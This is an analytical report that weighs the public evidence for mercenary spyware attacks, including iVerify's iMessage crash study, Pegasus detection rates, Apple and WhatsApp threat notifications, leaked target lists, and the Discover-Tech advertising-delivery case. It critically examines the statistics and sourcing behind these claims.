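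Published rates for these crashes differ by a factor of 16. The best figure, from the data table in iVerify's paper, is 0.0016 per cent of log files, or about one in 62,500. The paper's text gives less than 0.001 per cent, and the blog post announcing the study (iVerify, 2025) gives 0.0001 per cent. Orr (2025), in *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks*, reported that the crash appeared on fewer than 0.002 per cent of devices. That would be less than one phone in 50,000, so it must be a misreading of the figure for log files.

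The rarity of these crashes is weak evidence of an attack, because timing bugs tend to cause rare crashes even when no one is attacking. The same table shows that all imagent crashes together made up only 0.0042 per cent of the files. Nickname crashes were therefore about 38 per cent of imagent crashes, so this flaw was a common cause of them. iVerify's case depends much more on whose phones crashed than on how rare the crashes were.

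### The six phones

The announcement says iVerify believes an attacker targeted six devices. Four had "clear signatures" of the nickname flaw, and two had clear signs of successful exploitation. NBC News' *High-profile Americans’ iPhones may have been targeted in hacking campaign* reports that five of the owners were Americans working in politics, the media and AI, and the sixth was a European government official. Two people familiar with the investigation told NBC News that some of the Americans had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. iVerify has not named any of the owners.

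Most of the further evidence came from two phones. One belonged to the European official, who received a threat notification from Apple about 30 days after the phone had a nickname crash. The notification suggests that Apple had seen an attack on the official, but it doesn't connect that attack with the crash. Several spyware customers are likely to target a senior official, so an attack by one of them could have led to the notification while a bug caused the crash.

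On the other phone, iVerify found signs of a possible clean-up. Between 20 and 40 seconds after the crash, 18 folders for message attachments and related data were modified, and the examiners found the attachment folders empty. Attackers left a similar trace on the Kaspersky employees' phones, from which investigators later recovered the spyware. iVerify recovered no spyware and acknowledges in its paper that the owner might have deleted messages in bulk.

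The paper's discussion makes this evidence sound stronger than the timeline does. It describes deletions exactly 20 seconds after an anomalous crash "on two occasions", outside business hours. The timeline contains only one imagent crash, so the 20-second coincidence happened only once. The second batch of changes came about 80 days later, around the time the phone sent Apple an urgent crash report of some kind.

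Both of these phones had nickname crashes, so they are probably two of the four with signatures. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* instead counts the two phones with signs of exploitation separately from the four. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025) counts three phones with crashes. Whichever count is right, the paper describes no evidence from a phone without a crash, so it gives no details about at least two of the six.

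The public evidence that somebody attacked an AI company employee is especially thin and may consist of one crash log. The announcement says that some of the affected people were affiliated with "A.I. companies", while the paper refers only to technology companies and executives. Axios and NowSecure both mention a single AI company. No public account identifies the company, the number of its people affected, their jobs or what iVerify found on their phones. The Apple warning went to the European official, and nobody has said who owned the phone with the emptied folders.

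### Whether chance could explain the pattern

iVerify's main argument is that the crashes appeared only on phones of people whom sophisticated attackers would want to target. Its force depends on how many such people were in the sample. Suppose the crashes were ordinary faults, equally likely on every phone, and that a share *q* of the scanned phones belonged to high-risk people. The probability that six independent crashes would all fall on high-risk phones is *q* to the sixth power. Since only three or four phones are known to have had the crash, the smaller powers are more realistic.

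| High-risk share of phones (*q*) | All six by chance | All four by chance | All three by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6% | 13% |
| 80% | 26% | 41% | 51% |

The pattern would be very hard to explain by chance if a tenth of the phones belonged to high-risk people, but hardly surprising if four-fifths did.

iVerify has not published *q*. Its paper says there is no reason to think the sample leans heavily towards high-risk people, because the overwhelming majority of its users are "rank-and-file individuals". But when it lists its reasons for suspicion, the paper describes the affected phones as associated with organisations that have a heightened risk profile and a history of attacks. By that standard, a junior accountant at an AI company or a government agency counts as high-risk. The rank-and-file users include employees of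 technology companies, banks, non-profit organisations and government agencies, many of which sophisticated hackers have presumably attacked at some point. The share of high-risk phones could then be well above a tenth.

iVerify may also have decided what set the victims apart after seeing who they were. According to the announcement, each victim had previously been targeted by Chinese hackers, had business interests that concerned the Chinese Communist Party, or had campaigned against it. Almost anyone at a leading AI company would meet the second condition.

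The answer also depends on how often iVerify collected the logs. A business phone under continuous scanning is more likely to have its crashes recorded than a consumer's phone that sends in a file once a month or less, so *q* should be the high-risk share of the records. Campaign staff and journalists may also exchange messages with many new contacts. If so, they would receive more nickname updates than most people, which would give two updates more chances to collide. This is only a hypothesis, but it does not require an attacker.

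iVerify tried to answer the worry about bias by pointing to the size of its sample. It reasoned that phones vary by iOS version, model, region and user behaviour, with perhaps 10 to 20 common variants of each, and that about 1,000 devices would cover enough combinations. Ten variants of four characteristics already make 10,000 combinations. More importantly, a large sample of unusual customers is still unusual. The Harris campaign used iVerify and the Trump campaign did not, so even a bug that affected both campaigns equally would have shown up in iVerify's data only among Harris's staff.

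iVerify's finding would be much easier to assess if the company reported who owned the phones in the other 62 per cent of imagent crashes, which had nothing to do with nicknames. If the owners were ordinary consumers, the concentration of nickname crashes among prominent people would be hard to dismiss. If they too were mostly officials and campaign staff, the concentration would reflect iVerify's customers or their messaging habits.

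### Apple's denial and the outside views

In a statement that SecurityWeek printed, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed that anyone had carried out a targeted attack. He said data from phones in use pointed to a "conventional software bug" that Apple had found and fixed, and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence for its claims.

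Apple is better placed than anyone to settle the question because it can draw on crash reports from far more iPhones than iVerify can. If the same crash also occurred on ordinary people's phones, iVerify's main argument would fail. But Apple published no figures, and it has a commercial interest in the reputation of its phones. iVerify's paper also suggests that an attack using some other flaw may have caused the crashes as a side effect, which Apple's statement doesn't quite address. In that case, the nickname bug could be as ordinary as Apple says.

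iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, a former National Security Agency analyst, replied that the company had never claimed to have a smoking gun, only a large amount of circumstantial evidence. The paper states "moderate confidence" that somebody tried to exploit the phones and that at least one attempt succeeded. The announcement's "clear signs of successful exploitation" goes further than that.

Andrew Hoog, a co-founder of NowSecure, told NBC News that he found the analysis credible and consistent with nearly a decade of zero-click attacks. His company's article treats the attack as a fact. iVerify also names Patrick Wardle, the former NSA employee who commented on the Kaspersky attack, as one of the independent experts who vetted its findings. According to iVerify, these experts concluded that phone hacking is real and is happening in the United States, which could be true even if these crashes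 were not attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, summarised both positions without endorsing either.

Hoog's company and iVerify both sell protection against such attacks. iVerify has a direct interest in persuading employers that phones are unsafe, and Cole's public statements fit that interest. "The world is in a mobile security crisis right now," he said in an article that Fortune (2025) carried three days after the announcement. This interest doesn't make the crash data false, but it is a reason to rely more on the paper, which gives enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, than on the announcement.

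If there was an attack, it may not have involved mercenary spyware. iVerify said the choice of victims could point to China, but that it lacked enough evidence to attribute the attack. Chinese agencies have their own hacking tools. NSO told NBC News that it was not involved in the incidents, and nobody has linked the crashes to another vendor.

### Pegasus on executives' phones

iVerify's Pegasus findings are better evidence, because they rest on traces of a known product. They began with a feature that the company launched in May 2024 to let its users scan their own phones. Frielingsdorf (2024), in *iVerify Mobile Threat Investigation Uncovers New Pegasus Samples*, reported seven infections among 2,500 devices. Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of the company, dated one to late 2023 and the others to 2021 and 2022, and described one of the seven as only a potential infection.

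Press coverage of this result led many more people to have their phones scanned. *How Democratizing Threat Hunting is Changing Mobile Security* (Frielingsdorf, 2025) reported 11 new detections among 18,000 devices scanned in December 2024. Most of these victims were business executives. According to The Record, one was a European government official and the rest worked in private industry, in fields such as property, logistics and finance. Those willing to give a location were in Switzerland, Poland, Bahrain, Spain, the Czech Republic and Armenia. Neither account mentions a technology company.

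The Pegasus versions dated from 2021 to 2023. Attackers had used several versions against many of the victims and had spied on some for years. Only about half of the victims had received a warning from Apple. Cole said iVerify reported a case only if it could independently verify the owner's identity, which reduces the risk of false alarms but may leave out real infections. Outsiders cannot check the matches because iVerify has not published the victims' names or their forensic files.

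iVerify's arithmetic is less reliable than its detections appear to be.

| Scans | Devices | Pegasus detections | iVerify's rate per 1,000 | Calculated rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, from May 2024 | 2,500 (later "around 3,000") | 7 | 2.5 | 2.8 (2.3 with 3,000 devices) |
| December 2024 | 18,000 | 11 | Not stated | 0.6 |
| Both together | About 21,000 | 18 | About 1.5 | About 0.9 |

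The first discrepancy may be due to rounding, since seven infections among 2,800 devices would give exactly 2.5 per 1,000. The combined rate is a more serious mistake. Somebody may have averaged 2.5 and 0.6 to get about 1.5, as if the two groups were the same size. The second group was at least six times larger, so the correct figure is about 0.9.

### Why volunteers cannot give an infection rate

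Frielingsdorf acknowledged that the first group was weighted heavily towards likely targets and people who already suspected a problem. He argued that the rate in the second, larger group was closer to the true rate. It probably was, but nobody can tell how close, because those people had also chosen to scan their phones, many after reading about Pegasus.

The size of the error depends on who chooses to take part. If infected people are ten times as likely as everyone else to scan their phones, a true rate of 0.06 per 1,000 will look like roughly 0.6 among the volunteers. Scanning more volunteers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. A large multiple is plausible because people infected with Pegasus have often done something to attract a government's attention, and may well know it.

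The rate fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per 1,000 once a broader public began scanning. With only seven and 11 cases, chance could have made each rate considerably higher or lower, but their 95 per cent ranges, about 1.1 to 5.8 and 0.3 to 1.1, don't overlap. The drop is therefore probably real, and the change in who was scanning is the obvious explanation.

Applying the lower rate to everyone also gives an implausible total. Among a billion phones, 0.6 per 1,000 would mean 600,000 Pegasus infections, but the leaked 2021 list of numbers that NSO's clients had supposedly marked had only slightly more than 50,000 entries. Some infections leave no trace that a scanner can find, which lowers the measured rate by an unknown amount. iVerify's researchers argued that even a drastically lower rate would be significant, CyberScoop reported. That is reasonable, since somebody spied on the 18 people whose infections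 were detected, whatever the rate elsewhere.

The same problem affects the finding that most of the new victims were executives. Pegasus customers may have been more interested in business than researchers had realised. Executives may also have been over-represented among the people who downloaded the app, just as earlier investigations found journalists and activists because they examined those groups' phones. To distinguish between these explanations, iVerify would need to publish how many of the 18,000 people scanned were executives. The detections show that Pegasus operators attacked business people in several countries, but not that executives face a higher risk than other groups.

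### The results for 2026

By November 2026 the company was finding a different mix of spyware. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reported 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans and 0.7 per 1,000 in businesses. About three-quarters of the detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, a similar iPhone exploit kit. The rest were mercenary spyware such as Pegasus. Cole would say only that the number of consumer devices was in the hundreds of thousands, so nobody outside the company can check the rates. It is also unclear whether the rates are per scan, as Smalley reports, or per device, as Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) reports. The difference matters if people scan the same phone repeatedly.

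*Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) describes the rate as relatively steady, but the earlier rates covered only Pegasus, while the new one includes criminal kits. If mercenary spyware's one-quarter share also holds for consumers, their rate of mercenary spyware was about 0.27 per 1,000, less than half the December 2024 figure for Pegasus alone. This does not necessarily mean that governments are using less spyware, since the number of ordinary consumers scanning their phones had quadrupled, according to Cole. iVerify (2026) had also made the iPhone app free from March until May to help people check for Coruna.

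The business rate may be somewhat more useful to an employer, because companies usually install security software on many employees' phones at once, so who gets scanned depends less on individual suspicions. But companies that expect attacks are more likely to buy the software. iVerify attributes the lower business rate to enforced updates and better defences. If a quarter of business infections also involved mercenary spyware, the rate of mercenary infections would be roughly one phone in 6,000. Cole's estimate of 65 infections a year at an average Fortune 500 company is harder to reconcile with these numbers. It requires about 93,000 phones per company at the business rate, or about 61,000 at the consumer rate, so it looks like an extrapolation and not a count.

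iVerify's message about executives also changed. In early 2025 it stressed that most of the newly found Pegasus victims were business leaders. In 2026 it told businesses to stop concentrating on VIPs, because every employee in whose phone it found DarkSword or Coruna was at or below the level of managing director. This is what one would expect of criminals who attack whoever loads an infected page, but it is weak evidence that top executives are safer. If they own 1 per cent of the monitored phones and the risk is equal for everyone, 50 detections would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time.

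The criminal kits make it harder to interpret a detection on a technology employee's phone. Help Net Security reports that one person's iPhone infection began when an Instagram advert loaded as they scrolled, and that the attacker apparently wanted to steal cryptocurrency. DarkSword can also take saved passwords, which may give the attacker access to the employer's systems even if the employer was not the original target. The type of attacker can't be reliably identified from the kit alone. Jacobs reports in *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk* that Google saw several groups use DarkSword, and that researchers linked attacks in Turkey and Malaysia to a Turkish company, PARS Defense.

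Other organisations have corroborated much of iVerify's work on these kits. iVerify published its DarkSword findings alongside Google and the security company Lookout, and its researchers examined a full sample of the attack that used Coruna, which Google had described separately. Smalley says Coruna was stolen from a defence contractor and links it to Peter Williams, a former L3Harris Trenchant executive who pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits. If that is right, the code that Coruna shares with the attack on Kaspersky is more likely to be American in origin.

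The nickname study has no comparable support, since iVerify had crash logs and emptied folders but no malicious code for others to examine. In June 2025 the company promised to share any further important findings when its investigation ended. Smalley, Starks and Help Net Security mention none in their accounts of its 2026 report. In a March 2026 press release, iVerify nonetheless stated that reports from the previous year had shown spyware hitting technology executives and political campaigns. If it meant the six phones, it left out the "moderate confidence" qualifier it had used in its own paper.

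## Warnings sent by Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Apple rejected iVerify's interpretation of the iMessage crashes without publishing its own data. When it does think people were targeted, it warns them but doesn't tell them or anyone else how it knows. WhatsApp has disclosed more. The people warned include a man who built hacking tools for a living, one of the richest men in Italy and some senior employees of German companies. No employee of an AI company appears to have reported a warning.

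### What the recipient learns

Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, by email and through a banner on the recipient's account page. In 2026 it added an alert on the iPhone's lock screen and in the settings. The new alert begins "Apple detected a mercenary spyware attack targeted at your iPhone", according to Financial Express' *Did your iPhone get Apple's spyware alert?*

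In an earlier version, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024), Apple told recipients that the attack was probably aimed at them "because of who you are or what you do". This is standard wording, and Apple uses nearly the same phrase on its public support page to describe such attacks in general, so an engineer who receives it can't infer from it that the attacker was after their work.

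Apple does not tell recipients what it detected, who attacked them or whether the attack succeeded. On the support page, Apple says it relies solely on its own threat intelligence and investigations. It calls the warnings "high-confidence alerts" but concedes that it can never be absolutely certain. It does not give a threshold for sending one or a false alarm rate. Apple says it keeps this information secret because spyware makers would otherwise adapt. This is plausible, since a vendor that learned which trace had exposed its product would remove that trace.

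PetaPixel's *Apple Threat Notification Sent to Users in 110 Countries* (2026) lists "tech firms" first among the most common targets of mercenary spyware, ahead of journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Apple's support page lists only the last four. It mentions technology firms one sentence earlier, among the groups whose research has linked such attacks to states, and PetaPixel apparently merged the two sentences.

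WhatsApp sent its best-known warnings on 31 January 2025, to 90 users worldwide. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, whose message appears in Kowatek's *Journalist targeted on WhatsApp by Paragon spyware*. WhatsApp told him that in December it had interrupted the activities of a spyware company that it believed had attacked his device. It said he might have received a harmful file through the app, and the spyware might have accessed his data, including saved messages. He therefore learned the route of the attack and roughly when WhatsApp had stopped it, which Apple does not tell the people it warns. Because of these details and Citizen Lab's identification of the spyware as Paragon's Graphite, the WhatsApp warnings are close to confirmation that the recipients were targeted.

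Google warns account holders about all kinds of government-backed attackers, including those who only try to steal passwords by email, so many of its warnings do not involve mercenary spyware. In December 2025, however, it said it was warning several hundred accounts targeted since 2023 by customers of the spyware vendor Intellexa. Google named some of the countries involved, including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but did not give the targets' occupations.

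### The waves of August and October 2026

On 13 August 2026 Apple warned users in 110 countries. Apple confirmed that figure to the news site BleepingComputer, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026), and to TechCrunch, according to 9to5Mac.

The second wave began on 29 October, though it made headlines in November. The figure of 99 countries comes from Apple's message to the recipients. Smalley (2026) reports in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* that Costin Raiu, a threat researcher, posted a screenshot of the message and said he had verified several recipients' notifications. Apple did not answer her request for comment. In a post reproduced in РБК-Україна's *Нова хвиля шпигунських атак на iPhone*, Raiu described the wave as distinct from August's and tied to new attacks.

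Apple warned users in 92 countries in April 2024 and in 100 countries in 2025. The number of countries is a poor measure of scale, because a country with one recipient counts as much as a country with fifty. Apple has not published how many people it warned in either of the 2026 waves.

Access Now, whose helpline Apple recommends to recipients, received a record number of requests for help after the August alerts, according to Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs its investigators. He put the increase over earlier waves at about 30 to 40 per cent in *'Unprecedented' number of Apple users received recent spyware alert, say investigators*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ghanaian Times. This is only indirect evidence that more people were targeted. As Al-Maskati pointed out, this was also the first big wave with the lock-screen alert, which may have led a larger share of recipients to seek help.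 If that share had risen from 20 to 27 per cent, requests would have grown by 35 per cent with no additional targets.

The October wave reached several members of the Bundestag, staff from German federal ministries, and journalists. Some recipients had travelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz to Singapore, Japan and South Korea, according to a Der Spiegel report cited in Anews' *Apple sends spyware alerts to German delegation accompanying Merz on Asia trip* (2026). Hannah Neumann, a German member of the European Parliament, said that earlier rounds had each reached perhaps one foreign policy politician or staff member, and that this one was "very different" (Smalley, *Several German lawmakers and foreign policy staff received Apple warnings on spyware*, 2026).

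The Financial Times reported that the attackers used a zero-click flaw and needed only the targets' phone numbers. Officials thought a state was almost certainly behind the operation, according to Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert*, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker or the vendor.

### How often a warning means an infection

As a precaution, Germany's information security agency, the BSI, told recipients to assume that their phones were infected and replace them. The agency said it did not know whether the warnings reflected infections or only attempts, Cybernews' *Mysteriöse iPhone-Malware alarmiert deutsche Politiker* reports. A minister in Thailand, where politicians also received warnings, likewise distinguished between infections and attempts after officials met Apple in November, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware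 Alerts [Report]*.

Forensic examiners have often found spyware after a warning. Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?* mentions confirmed cases in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes a zero-click Pegasus infection on the iPhone of someone Apple had warned. Such results suggest that Apple's confidence in its warnings is generally justified. The attacks' success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many recipients had their phones examined or how many of those examinations found nothing. After the October wave, Raiu told Smalley that the logs he had seen so far contained no signs of compromise.

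In the Serbian case, Citizen Lab dated the infection to December 2025 and January 2026. Dagens PS's *Spionvarning i 99 länder* connects the discovery with the August wave. If that is right, Apple's warning came more than six months after the attack. Some victims never get a warning, as iVerify's Pegasus detections showed, so the lack of one does not rule out an infection.

### The exploit developer

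The recipient whose job is most relevant to technology workers had made hacking tools for Trenchant, the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits and surveillance tools. Trenchant suspected him of leaking some of its tools and fired him. Weeks later, Apple warned him that somebody had targeted his personal iPhone with mercenary spyware. TechCrunch reporter Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, who broke the story in October 2025, thought this might be one of the first documented cases of spyware targeting someone who develops zero-days.

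The developer says the accusation was false and believes it led to the attack. Later events make his denial more credible. In early 2026 a US court imprisoned Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive who had admitted stealing exploits, for selling them to a Russian broker. CyberScoop mentions the case in its coverage of the Coruna kit. The case does not formally clear the developer of everything Trenchant suspected, but it shows that somebody far more senior was responsible for at least part of the company's leak.

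If he is right about the motive, the most likely attacker is a government agency looking for the source of the leak. Alternatively, another government might have wanted what he knew about unpatched flaws. According to *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026), two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that his former employer, Trenchant, had at least partly developed Coruna, the kit that later spread to suspected spies and criminals.

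His theory assumes that the attack came after the accusation, but the date of Apple's warning doesn't show when the attack happened. If Apple took months to warn him, the attack may have come before the accusation, while he was still working at Trenchant. In that case, interest in his exploits would explain the attack better than a leak inquiry. Either way, the attacker would have chosen him for his work, and no personal or political motive has emerged. Among the known warnings, this is therefore the strongest evidence that someone was targeted because of their job, although the claim that he was attacked depends on Apple's warning.

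TechCrunch reported that a forensic expert's initial check of the phone found no sign of infection. The expert recommended a deeper analysis, but the developer was not comfortable handing over the full backup it required. Traces of a known spyware product in that backup would have confirmed an infection and probably dated it, helping to decide between the two explanations. They would not necessarily have identified the customer, and a second clean result would have left the question of infection largely open.

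### Business people in Italy and Germany

Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, a financier and newspaper publisher, was among the Italians who received WhatsApp's warning in January 2025. IrpiMedia, an investigative news organisation, verified this with the newspaper La Stampa. No other evidence about his case is public. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Graphite was "found" on his smartphone, but the only basis it gave was the WhatsApp message, which is evidence of an attack but doesn't show that anyone examined the phone.

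In March 2026 prosecutors said their investigation had independently confirmed that attackers hacked Cancellato and two immigration activists at the same time in late 2024 (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2026, *Italy*). Caltagirone was not one of the three.

Panagiotopoulos mentioned more than one leading business person when he described the Italian scandal, but Caltagirone appears to be the only executive whose warning reporters have verified. Until others come forward or someone publishes the evidence, the claim that there were more is only an allegation.

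Nobody has established why an operator chose Caltagirone. He was central to a major banking deal from the end of 2024, so the timing suggests an interest in his business. But he also owns newspapers, and two of the other known Italian targets, Cancellato and the activist Luca Casarini, have nothing to do with banking. The Italian government denied that its intelligence services had put journalists under surveillance and said the campaign had reached people in more than a dozen other European countries, according to The Record's *Italy says Paragon spyware targeted victims in dozens of European countries*. The motive for targeting Caltagirone had no apparent connection with technology.

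The German cases from October 2026 may be closer to the subject. Presse Augsburg's *Grünen-Chefin Brantner erhielt Apple-Warnung vor möglichem Hack* cites a Der Spiegel report that Apple had warned employees, some of them senior, at German companies. According to *Spyware-Verdacht über die Politik hinaus* (Amberg, 2026), Kevin Hofius of Cybersicherheitsstelle Berlin, a cybersecurity office, said that companies in Berlin had received Apple warnings on work phones.

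Neither report names a company or an industry. A warning on a work phone doesn't show that the attacker wanted the employer's secrets, because many people use one phone for both work and personal life. If some of the senior employees had travelled with Merz, the attacker might have been interested in the delegation rather than their companies. A cluster of warnings inside one company would point more clearly to the employer as the target, but nobody has reported one.

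### Why technology workers are hard to find

The recipients who have spoken publicly about the 2026 waves of warnings include journalists, politicians and soldiers. One of the soldiers, who is fighting in Ukraine's armed forces, first thought the alert was a scam. He told TechCrunch that he would not have thought himself important enough to be targeted, and that he knew of others in the military who had received the same warning. Ragıp Soylu, the Turkey bureau chief of Middle East Eye, said his October warning was his third that year.

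Searching by country does little to identify recipients who worked in technology. Apple warned more than a dozen Iranians before the war with Israel in 2025, but 9to5Mac does not give their occupations. In 2023, Amnesty reported finding traces of Pegasus on the phones of two Indian recipients, both journalists. Among recipients whose name or job is public, only the exploit developer clearly worked in technology, and he worked for a defence contractor.

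This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because warnings sent to people in other professions are more likely to become public cases. Access Now runs its helpline for civil society groups and human rights defenders, and Citizen Lab also works mainly with them. Journalists and activists who receive a warning often have reasons to publicise it. An engineer at an AI company would be more likely to go to the employer's security team, which has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting an investigation or avoiding questions about what the attackers obtained.

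No company that sends these warnings appears to have published a breakdown of recipients by occupation. Apple may not be able to produce a good one because it knows more about its customers' accounts and devices than about their jobs. WhatsApp disclosed a total of 90 recipients, most of whom have never been publicly identified. Employers could fill part of the gap by counting the warnings their staff report, but no AI company appears to have released such a count.

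## Leaked number lists and advertising records

Leaked lists and advertising records are weaker evidence than threat notifications because they prove only exposure. Readers may mistake them for lists of victims because they include well-known technology names, such as Telegram's founder and the chipmaker Nvidia.

### The Pegasus Project list

In July 2021, 17 news organisations began publishing stories based on the leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit group, coordinated the work, called the Pegasus Project, and Amnesty International's Security Lab examined phones. The list contained no names, but reporters matched more than 1,000 of the numbers to people in over 50 countries. The Washington Post counted at least 65 business executives among them, along with 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials.

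The best-known technology executive on the list was Pavel Durov, who founded and runs the messaging service Telegram. The Guardian reported that the list included a British mobile number belonging to him. Durov replied that he had known about the listing for years and had long assumed that governments could get into his phones. Nobody has published an examination of the phone, so it is not known whether anyone attacked it. A government might have been interested in Durov because of Telegram's users, or because he was a wealthy Russian who had left Russia after a dispute with the authorities.

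The Indian news site The Wire found that the leaked list included a number Anil Ambani had used. His business group included a mobile operator, Reliance Communications, but The Wire linked the listing to a disputed contract for French fighter jets, in which the group was a partner.

The publishers did not reveal where the list came from, and NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets. The company suggested that the numbers might come from a lookup service that mobile operators and others use to check whether a phone is active and on which network. This would not clear NSO's customers, because a customer planning an attack has good reason to run such a check first. Amnesty said it had never presented the list as NSO's record of targets, and some reports wrongly treated this statement as a retraction.

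Tests of the phones themselves are better evidence of what the list was. Amnesty tested 67 phones whose numbers were on it and found traces of Pegasus on 37. Of these, 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempt. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. On some phones, the first trace of Pegasus appeared shortly after the time recorded beside the number on the list, in a few cases within seconds. Numbers collected for an unrelated purpose would not produce that pattern, so at least part of the list was almost certainly connected with Pegasus operations.

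The owners of the 67 phones, like iVerify's volunteers, were not a random sample, and many were journalists and activists. The 55 per cent rate among them therefore cannot be used as the chance that Durov or Ambani was targeted. Similarly, Artemis Seaford's name on the leaked Greek list became strong evidence only after examiners had tested her phone.

### The Israeli police list

In February 2022 the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist alleged that the police had used Pegasus without court orders to hack the phones of 26 people, whom it named. They included Stella Handler, a former chief executive of Bezeq, the country's largest telecommunications company, and Ilan Yeshua, a former chief executive of Walla, a news site that Bezeq had owned. Calcalist did not publish forensic evidence for the claims.

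Deputy attorney general Amit Merari led an official inquiry with two former officials of the Shin Bet security service. Two weeks after the list appeared, the team reported no indication that the police had used Pegasus without a court order against anyone on it. The police had obtained orders covering three of the 26 people named, tried to infect two phones and succeeded with one. If that is right, the police never tried to infect the phones of at least 24 of them with Pegasus. In its final report that August, the team again found no hacking without court orders, but it found that the police's spyware had collected more data than the law allowed.

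The inquiry was not fully independent, since it worked for the justice system and relied on records from the police's spyware systems. But Calcalist published nothing comparable to those records, so the inquiry's account is better supported. The claims about Handler and Yeshua are unsupported allegations, which are weaker evidence than Durov's listing.

Even if an attack were proven, it would probably have had little to do with telecommunications technology. Handler and Yeshua had both run companies at the centre of a corruption case against Benjamin Netanyahu, whom prosecutors accused of helping Bezeq in return for favourable coverage on Walla. Police investigating the case would have wanted to know what the two executives knew about the alleged deal.

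### How an advertising auction reveals a device

The advertising records are much larger and come with better technical evidence. On 15 October 2026, Citizen Lab and Confiant, a New York company that detects malicious adverts, published coordinated reports on the Israeli firm Discover-Tech. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* describes how the firm's adverts delivered Candiru's spyware to devices at the news network Al Jazeera. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Discover-Tech presented itself as an ordinary demand-side platform, which bids for advertising space on behalf of others.

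Websites and apps sell most space for targeted adverts by automatic auction while a page or app is loading. The site or app passes details of the visitor to an exchange, run by a company such as Google, which sends them to potential buyers in a bid request. The request can include the device's IP address (its address on the internet), identifiers for the device, and an approximate or sometimes precise location. Buyers have a fraction of a second to make an offer. The winner's advert is shown to the visitor, but all the buyers who were sent the request have received the visitor's details.

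An IP address can reveal where somebody works. Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, so anyone who sees a request from a large company's office can often identify the company. If the request also contains a phone's advertising identifier, a buyer of advertising records can recognise the same phone when it later connects from the owner's home or a hotel.

The buyer learns more once the advert loads, because adverts can contain code that runs in the browser or app. Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware* reports that Discover-Tech's adverts also collected cookies and login tokens from the sites that displayed them. A login token proves to a website that a user has already signed in, so someone who copies it may be able to use the account without a password. According to Confiant, each advert added to a store of data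 that linked devices, addresses and identities.

### How selected devices received attack code

Discover-Tech ran a platform called Controlium, which let spyware companies search this data for particular people and send them adverts. The adverts were often for ordinary products such as phones or earbuds. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Some internet ads aren’t just annoying — they’re dangerous*, the advert could then contact a remote server, which checked whether the device belonged to an intended target. If it did, the server could return code that exploited a software flaw and installed the spyware without the target clicking anything.

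Intellexa's leaked documents had already described a similar method, Aladdin, but they were the vendor's own account of its product. Citizen Lab had network logs from Al Jazeera in which devices repeatedly made the same sequence of connections, first to Discover-Tech's domains, then to a Candiru server that checked the devices, and finally to a Candiru server that controlled infected machines. The researchers also recovered a file from a compromised Windows device containing the addresses of control servers, which matched the technical fingerprint that Citizen Lab uses to recognise Candiru's servers.

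On this basis, Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Candiru's spyware had infected at least 45 Windows devices at Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025. For most of these confirmed infections, the public evidence is network logs, not files from the device. Al Jazeera condemned the attacks on its staff in a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation*. None of the accounts identifies the customer, though the network's reporting is an obvious motive.

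Some coverage misdescribes the 45 confirmed infections. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, refers to devices used by at least 45 journalists, but one person can have two devices, and not everyone at a news network is a journalist. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* states that the adverts installed spyware on phones, but the confirmed infections were all on Windows devices, so an employer that checked only phones would have missed them. The platform may well have been used against phones too, since Citizen Lab linked it to Bindecy, an Israeli company that specialises in zero-click phone exploits.

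### The companies behind the adverts

Candiru was founded in 2014 and reportedly received funding from an investment group that two of NSO's founders helped set up, according to Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*. It now operates as Integrity Labs under its new American owner.

Discover-Tech also has ties to people associated with Intellexa. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* reports that Discover-Tech's shareholders between 2020 and 2026 included a company linked to Sara Hamou, one of the four people convicted in the Greek Predator trial. Eric Banoun, a director from 2020 to 2025, had co-founded two surveillance firms with close ties to NSO and Intellexa. These connections make it harder to believe that Discover-Tech was merely an advertising business misused by spyware customers, but they do not show that Hamou or Banoun knew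 about the attack on Al Jazeera.

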